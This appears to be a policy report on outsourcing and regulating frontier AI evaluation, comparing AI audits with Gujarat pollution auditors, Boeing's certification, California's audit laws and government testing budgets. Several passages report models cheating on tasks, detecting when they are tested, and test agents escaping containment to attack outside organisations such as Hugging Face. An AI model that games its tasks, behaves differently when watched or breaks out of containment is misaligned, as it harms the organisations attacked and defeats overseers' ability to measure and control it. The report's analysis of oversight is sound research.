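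The evaluators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other staff may now tell evaluators less.

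### One model, two very different scores

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

Both answers can be reasonable. A run in which the model cheated is a failure if an official wants to know whether it can be trusted with a week of honest work, but some kinds of cheating are a dangerous ability if the concern is what a model might achieve by any means. An official who received only one figure could draw the wrong conclusion. A government buying a test should settle how the evaluator will count cheating before it sees the results, and ask for the score both ways.

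Evaluators have no settled way to answer many of the questions that governments most want answered. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, writes that there is no agreed way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature when they don't yet make claims about risk that an auditor could clearly verify.

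Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, believes that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is more positive about what tests can still show, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat to pursue any long-term goal beyond the task. Such evidence is useful to a government, but it applies only to current models.

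### What outsourcing changed

A company, a contractor and a government institute all ran capable models with weakened safeguards and failed to contain them, so hiring a contractor did not by itself cause models to attack real organisations. OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. AISI's staff had an incident in July 2026 after deliberately giving Mythos 5 internet access, as Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a ministry had brought Irregular's work in-house, it would have needed the same precautions and might have made the same mistakes.

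Outsourcing contributed to the mistake in Irregular's tests. The people who wrote the instructions and the people who ran the machines worked for different companies and had different ideas about the internet connection. Colleagues can misunderstand one another too, but they can more easily look at the same settings and logs. The fault also affected several developers because they shared a supplier. A government that hired Irregular as a check on those developers would have been relying on the same environment that had misled them.

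Each organisation that handles unreleased models is another target for attackers. METR (2026) reports that thieves stole a key to its paid access to public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. Its initial scan found no evidence that models had attacked outsiders during its own tests.

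Irregular has responded by cutting off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to Semafor. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Some tests may be worth the risk of a live connection, but the government would need to make that decision itself, and the contract would have to name who checks the connections before each round, who watches the model while it runs, and who can stop it. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they run its unreleased models without safeguards. Accreditation rules could apply such conditions to all evaluators, but a ministry can already write them into its next contract.

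## Private inspectors under public rules, from Indian factories to AI audit laws

A ministry can write security conditions only into the contracts it signs. Much of the outside testing of AI models happens under contracts between evaluators and developers, so a government that wants to rely on those tests needs rules for the evaluators themselves. California passed two laws of this kind in September 2026, but it is too early to know whether they will make AI audits more honest. The best evidence on regulating private inspectors comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

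### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The state's High Court introduced the scheme because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution standards. An auditor visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution board.

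The scheme had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to employ qualified staff and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for a false report and close a plant that failed to submit an audit report.

But each plant chose its own auditor and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The board didn't trust the reports and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to end the audits, arguing that the board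 never followed up on them.

The researchers worked with the board to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
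- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

To work out this pay, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

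Δ = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely they vary. The researchers averaged the scores for six water pollutants and for three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so rewarding accuracy did not raise total fees. An auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score near zero, so the formula was better at detecting auditors who consistently favoured the plant.

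### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to arouse suspicion than very low readings.

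Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to make such a false report, a fall of about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement probably came from the incentives and not from selecting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The board reserved its harshest penalties, such as having a plant's electricity cut off, for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

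The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, so an auditor would usually have made more money by inventing the readings. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, second visits would do little to stop an audit firm from winning business through a reputation for leniency.

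### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries, and a gap between two test results is harder to interpret for AI than for pollution. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings suggested that the auditor was wrong. With an AI model, a gap may only mean that the second team found better prompts, so the first report could be wrong without being dishonest.

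An AI audit is in one respect easier to check than a factory audit, because a factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. A second team can then rerun the auditor's prompts on that copy, which would at least show whether the auditor ran the tests it reported.

The number of auditors is another difference. In the first year of the experiment, 42 firms were doing much the same job, so the researchers could assign them at random. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so random assignment could send a group of biologists to test a model's hacking ability. A regulator could instead pick a suitable evaluator itself, which would still keep the developer from choosing a lenient one.

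A regulator would also have to check a larger share of AI audits. Suppose an auditor in Gujarat falsified reports on 10 plants, and each plant had a 20 percent chance of a second visit to check the report. The chance of at least one check would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. At the same rate, an AI auditor who filed one false report would face only a 20 percent chance of a check. Since there are only a handful of leading AI developers, a regulator could have a second team repeat part of every audit.

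### What Boeing's regulator did not know

An honest inspector can still miss a danger that the company has not disclosed. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, even though new aircraft are among the products that U.S. government agencies examine most closely.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers. These employees check designs on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions. At Boeing, they worked on certifying the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017.

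The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it to make small adjustments at high speeds. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

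The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known about the change to MCAS. But key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told investigators they had not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. So when the FAA approved leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, the responsible officials did not know how powerful the software had become.

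A House committee found that Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated by mistake, and had described the outcome as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test result, but the committee found no sign that they had passed it on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

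Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not end delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command, and report later changes to them. The FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and these employees must be able to speak directly to FAA staff. The law forbids managers from interfering with their work. Before delegating the decision on a critical new feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

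These changes addressed the right problems, but the representatives still worked for Boeing. In 2024 an expert panel that the law had created found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder but still possible, particularly in decisions about pay. A company that can cut an inspector's salary can still influence her, even if the law protects her right to speak.

AI developers could easily repeat the failure to report a late change. They may train a model further, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards after an evaluator has finished. An audit law therefore must require the developer to report such changes, and the auditor must know the company well enough to notice when it doesn't.

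### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for private audits under public oversight, addresses late changes. Each audit finding would come with conditions and would lapse if they no longer held. Auditors would combine periodic reviews with automatic monitoring, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions.

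The proposal gives several reasons for using private auditors. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves. Publishing more information would not solve this, because some of it has to stay confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret. Relying entirely on governments would work only if they had enough expertise and staff and could move fast enough to keep standards high. An industry of private auditors, some of them non-profits, could hire specialists and change its methods as the technology changes.

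Good evidence shows that governments have trouble with all of this, but private auditors must recruit from the same small group of experts. The proposal itself lists growing quickly without losing quality as one of its main challenges. The misconfigured tests of 2026 also showed that specialist private firms can make basic mistakes. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, which could expect more work if audits became common. That interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it's a reason to look closely at who would supervise the auditors.

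The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current outside assessments | Recommended as a minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
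| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit would have been a weak defence against what happened at Boeing, since the auditor would have depended on documents that did not mention the change. An AAL-2 audit would have given the auditor a better chance of finding the change. If a company actively hides something, only an AAL-4 audit is meant to detect it, and nobody yet knows how to carry one out. A government that demands an "independent audit" without naming a level could get something much less thorough than it expected.

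The proposal recommends a non-profit body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals. It decides which firms may audit American public companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. The AI version would submit its standards to the government for final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

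This would provide some of the checking that Gujarat's old system lacked, but audited companies still choose and pay their accountants. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

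*Frontier AI Auditing* recognises that payment by the audited company is a problem and calls for urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, it recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. These could, for instance, fix the auditor's access and right to publish, so that a developer couldn't look for an evaluator who would accept less of either. A developer could still choose the evaluator it expected to be most lenient.

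### California's rules for AI auditors

California has begun by regulating AI auditors, without requiring developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

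AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without being on it. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, an auditor might check whether a developer is following the safety framework that another state law, SB 53, requires it to publish. The developer writes that framework itself, so it could pass such an audit by carefully following weak rules.

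According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, conflict-of-interest rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking on a client if a financial or business interest would be expected to affect their judgement. Auditors also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. They can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, according to a CalMatters bill summary. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting records for at least 10 years. If the state's Government Operations Agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

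SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary status. Auditors who can demonstrate expertise in AI risks may apply to become "independent verification organizations". The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must create procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, poor standards, false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

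The ban on payment by result offers limited protection, because a company can still reward a lenient auditor with the next contract. A plant in Gujarat could pay the same fee for a good report or a bad one and still hire a different auditor the next year. California's other protections resemble Gujarat's old rules, which set qualifications, limited repeat work and allowed auditors to be struck off. Under those rules, 29 percent of the audits gave false readings. California's protections will probably work better if the agency investigates actively, but neither law provides for an independent team to repeat the auditors' tests.

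SB 813 also does not require verification organisations to send the state their findings about a company. They must submit an annual report on their own methods, management and sources of funding, and can remove sensitive information from it. An official could read the report without learning whether any of the organisation's clients had failed.

The law does give companies a reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Dropping that presumption was sensible, because a certificate with that much value in court would have given developers more reason to look for an auditor who gave one easily.

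The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that California was creating its own audit rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 reduces this problem by requiring the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have commissioned under similar rules. OpenAI supported both bills, which at that point did not require it to buy an audit.

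### Making audits compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which should give evaluators steadier work than a voluntary system would. But Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and a plant that needed a report every year had a reason to buy a cheap, favourable one. Whether auditors report honestly depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their results.

California may also make audits compulsory. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them sooner. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives deadlines of May 2027 for the verification organisations' criteria and December 2027 for the main work on the register. He also asked for advice on stronger measures, including placing outside monitors in AI companies.

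Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November, state officials working with four outside experts recommended that California set minimum safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models. That would address the weakness of auditing companies against rules they wrote themselves. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would turn these standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

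Under the recommendations, the state would also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they keep getting work. METR takes no fees from those companies, so the pressure on it comes from its need for access. A central fund would not remove that pressure, but assignment by the state could if the law also required developers to give the assigned evaluator access.

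The companies would apparently still pay the auditors, because the report suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Some of that money could instead pay for second teams to repeat the tests, which would do more to keep auditors honest. A percentage surcharge adds more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one, which is a drawback if companies can negotiate the fee. Gujarat's reformers avoided price competition by fixing the fee in advance at a level that covered the work.

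The report also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown on strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. For less urgent findings, the state could revise its standards or require repairs, which would be closer to how a pollution board deals with most plants. All of this needs legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

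### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a much lighter approach. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

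The board committee is a useful addition. Boeing's board set up a permanent aerospace safety committee only in 2019, after both crashes. A committee that hears directly from an outside auditor depends less on managers who want to release a product on time. But its members still have a duty to shareholders and may be reluctant to delay a valuable model while competitors release theirs.

Nobody outside the companies checks the auditors. Desai (2026) raises this objection in the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO*, asking who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but her question is still a good one. The accord gives an auditor less reason to be strict than even Gujarat's old rules did, because under those rules the pollution board received the reports and could punish both the auditor and the factory.

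The schemes differ most in who controls the auditor:

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, in theory | The plant and the board |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of readings | The plant and the board |
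| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Probably the company, on standard terms | Probably the company, until there is an alternative | A non-profit with government-approved standards | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
| California's two laws | The company, if it wants an audit | The company | A state agency, through registration and investigations | The company; SB 813 doesn't require it to go to the state |
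| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | Apparently the company | The state, which could revoke licences | State regulators, unredacted |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Nobody outside the company | A committee of the company's board |

### Remedies for conflicts of interest

Most of the AI schemes try to limit conflicts of interest through disclosure, waiting periods and bans on certain relationships. These rules are useful because they would catch an auditor who owned shares in a developer or was about to join its staff. But an auditor whose income or access still depends on the company's goodwill would keep its main conflict of interest.

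Evidence from finance suggests that this dependence affects judgement even among large professional firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. This finding is consistent with the results from Gujarat, although the study was not an experiment.

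California could test the stronger remedies before it has a perfect system. The state could collect a fixed audit fee from each large developer, choose an evaluator with the right speciality, and have another team repeat part of the work on a saved copy of the model. The developer could object to an evaluator for having a real conflict of interest, but not just for being strict. Both teams would send their reports to the state and the company at the same time.

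This arrangement would cost more than California's current one and need officials who could judge whether two test results differed because of dishonesty, poor work or better prompting. An evaluator assigned by the state could still go easy on a developer if it hoped to sell the company consulting services the following year. The simplest solution is to bar evaluators from other paid work for the developer during the audit and for a year or two afterwards, even if that shrinks an already small field.

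## How the cases compare in staff, money and access

If California chooses evaluators for AI companies, it will need officials who can tell a thorough test from a poor one. The programmes described so far differ widely in their number of such staff, funding, access and powers.

| Programme | Money | Technical staff | Access to models | Legal power over developers | Who does the work | Results published? |
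|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | Over 100 | Unreleased models, by agreement | None | Mostly its own staff | Some |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Perhaps 40 at most | Unreleased models from five US developers, by agreement; Chinese open-weight models | None | Its own staff, with AISI and Scale AI | Mostly on Chinese models |
| EU AI Office | €9 million for contractors over about three years, plus salaries | About 40 in the safety unit | It can demand access | Orders and fines | Its own staff and contractors | None from the contractors yet |
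| NNSA nuclear tests | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Claude models, by agreement | None | Weapons laboratories | Only the accuracy of Anthropic's filter |
| TrojAI | Undisclosed | Four outside research groups | Models that the testers prepared | Not needed | Outside teams, with NIST as tester | Yes |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | Seven teams in the final | Commercial models | Not needed | Competing teams | Yes, with the software |
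| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | 60 outside projects | Public and open-weight models | Not needed | Mostly academics and non-profits | Too early |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million in total | Outside teams | Little needed | Not needed | Universities and companies | Too early for the current projects |

These sums cover different things. AISI's budget includes staff pay, the EU figure covers only contractors, and DARPA's prize total excludes the teams' own costs. Per year, the EU contracts are worth less than a twentieth of AISI's budget.

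AISI has more than twice as many specialists as the EU's safety unit but none of its legal powers. These comparisons don't show how many people would be enough.

### Estimates from other industries

Stein and colleagues tried to work out a sufficient number from the regulated industries they compared. They rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on several factors, including the four associated with heavier state involvement: harm, uncertainty, secrecy and the cost of checking claims. Public bodies also tended to carry out more of the inspections where a few companies dominated the market.

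For each industry, they estimated how many public employees do this work and divided the number by the industry's revenue. They then scaled the result to the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024:

staff for AI = (inspection staff ÷ industry revenue in $ billions) × 25

In aviation, about 1,820 staff oversee an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 staff per billion dollars. At the same ratio, an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue would have about 720 staff overseeing it.

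| Industry | Public staff per $1 billion of revenue | Range scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices and company accounts | Under 0.3 each | Under 30 each |

From this, Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction like the United States may need hundreds of public staff to inspect advanced AI. That follows only if AI is more like aviation than accounting, and their ratings do not settle whether it is. AI's average score across all the factors ranges from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how the industry and its risks develop, compared with 1.43 for accounting and 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity.

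The staff numbers are rough too. The FAA's Flight Standards service employed 5,140 people, and the estimate assumes that they were split equally among three areas of work. For nuclear cybersecurity, the appendix lists 66.7 staff per billion dollars of revenue, but its own figures of 36 staff and about $0.36 billion give 100. Using 100 would raise the estimate for AI to 2,500 staff.

Some of the ratings rely on loosely related proxies. For example, the study judged the possible harm from medical software by using an entry in Britain's National Risk Register about accidents involving dangerous goods.

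Power grids are an exception, and one exception matters a lot when the comparison covers so few industries. The grid regulator writes standards and leaves most of the inspecting to others, yet its scaled staff is about twice that of the medical device regulator, which is involved in every step. So a public body that does more of the work doesn't reliably have more staff.

The study also does not show whether any of these regulators had enough staff. An agency's size may reflect old budget fights or a famous accident. The FAA had one of the largest staffs in the comparison and still missed the danger in the 737 MAX. The aviation figure excludes the manufacturers' employees who do much of the FAA's checking.

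Stein and colleagues acknowledge that revenue is also a poor measure of the workload. The AI industry has grown several-fold since they wrote. At $100 billion in revenue, their method would give about 2,900 people using the aviation ratio and 650 using the medical one. But a model doesn't take longer to test because more people pay for it. The workload depends more on the number of new models and the difficulty of the tests.

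### Counting the work on each model

A second estimate in the same study starts from the tests. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it would take to test one advanced model. The most demanding tests were of four kinds:

- red-teaming by subject experts, such as chemists
- elicitation of abilities and tendencies with extra tools or white-box access
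- experiments on how people use the model and what it does to them
- studies of its wider effects on society

Each of the four would take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks turned out to be serious, so together they would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. A government that tested ten models a year would need 400 to 4,000 person-months, or about 33 to 333 people working full time.

Ten models a year may be too few. AISI tested more than 30 in roughly its first two years, and testing 15 a year would take 50 to 500 people. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to develop new tests, such as the 20 months spent on DualChem. Tests also need replacing as models improve. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) describes models improving faster than anyone can build hacking tests for them. But the full range is probably too wide,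 because all four kinds of test are unlikely to require the least work, or the most, for the same model.

AISI's 100 technical staff fall within the range. If they did nothing else, they could test 30 models a year at 40 person-months each, but only three at 400. They also work on other research, software and grants, so AISI can't test every model fully, and its three tiers of testing help it ration staff time.

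CAISI's staffing is much tighter. If it had 40 staff, they could test 12 models a year at the low estimate of 40 person-months per model, and about one at the high estimate. By May 2026, 21 months after its first access agreements, NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations. Even at the low estimate, 40 evaluations would have taken 1,600 person-months, but 40 people could supply only 840 in that time. Most of the evaluations must have been much smaller than the estimates assume, perhaps covering a single subject.

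### More people cannot make up for late access

American officials in nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and medical devices can get information on demand, including for random inspections, while AISI and CAISI have to ask for it. The staffing estimates are therefore based on regulators with much stronger rights to information, and hiring more people would not give AI testers those rights.

Short deadlines make this worse. Forty person-months is about 173 person-weeks, so a government with one week before a release would need 173 people. That is more than AISI's technical staff, and many of the steps can't be done at the same time because they depend on earlier results. With the 20 business days that the EU's code considers appropriate, about 43 people could do the same work. Three extra weeks of access would therefore help a small institute more than doubling its staff.

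A government could also cover busy periods without employing extra staff all year. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of accredited specialists from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that officials can call on them quickly. This would suit AI releases, which come at irregular intervals, but the specialists would need clearances and conflict-of-interest checks before a model arrived.

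### The cost of computing

Computing is a cheap part of many tests, and testers are tempted to set a low limit on it and keep it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows how misleading results under a low limit can be. AISI gave models different allowances of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and measured how their scores changed.

For hacking, it estimated the length of task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The best recent models managed tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the first result would greatly underestimate the models' abilities.

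A low token limit also makes progress look slower. Newer models make better use of extra computing, so progress over the past year looks about 60 percent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. No model finished AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network with a limit below 30 million tokens. A government that kept the same low limit each year to compare models fairly would increasingly miss what the newest ones could do.

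More computing doesn't help with every kind of test. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing allowance. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat score can also result from how the testers set up the task, so it recommends reporting the set-up along with scores over a range of computing budgets.

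A single large run is still affordable. According to The Decoder, 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the Claude price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2. A test limited to that many tokens shows what an attacker could do for $2, and real attackers can spend more.

Testing is expensive because each task is repeated. If a model gets ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks and uses its full token allowance every time, then at $0.85 per million tokens the total is about $1,700 with an allowance of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and $33,000 with 50 million. Even the larger sum is small compared with staff costs, which come to about $830,000 for forty person-months if each person costs $250,000 a year.

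Longer tasks could change this. AISI finds that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take:

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1

It also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise faster than the formula implies, since by the formula an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The formula and the figures come from unfinished work, so a government shouldn't base a long-term budget on either.

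If week-long tasks take a billion tokens, each attempt would cost $850 at the same price per token. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $850,000. Repeating this in five subjects for ten models a year would cost $42.5 million, more than four times CAISSI's budget and about half of AISI's. That price per token may fall, but testers are likely to want longer tasks as models improve.

Testers can save some of this money by stopping when further runs would add little. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones. Until it can, a small institute would do better to test fewer models with a larger budget for each than to test every model cheaply, at least for hacking.

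### Can AI agents do the work?

AI agents are much cheaper than researchers, and one study suggests they can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and used the score to decide what to try next.

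For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method made no improvement on one test, its score was zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more test secret from the agents. The agents' top method improved the result on the secret test for all ten problems.

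Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processors used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person would earn in eight hours.

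Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea but couldn't test and improve it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal scored above zero under the rules. Anthropic also sells the model that did the work. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly for a solution when people supply a reliable way to score attempts, but much weaker evidence that they are better researchers than people.

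Agents did much worse without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for processors. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference. For one paper, the graders included staff from AISI.

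The agents got 2 out of 6 for one paper and 1 out of 6 for the other, both clear rejections. They did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, which most of the specialists surveyed beforehand had not expected. But they tested their most ambitious ideas with small, weak experiments, dropped those ideas within ten hours, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction.

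The sample was tiny, at two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults, so the problem was not limited to one model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

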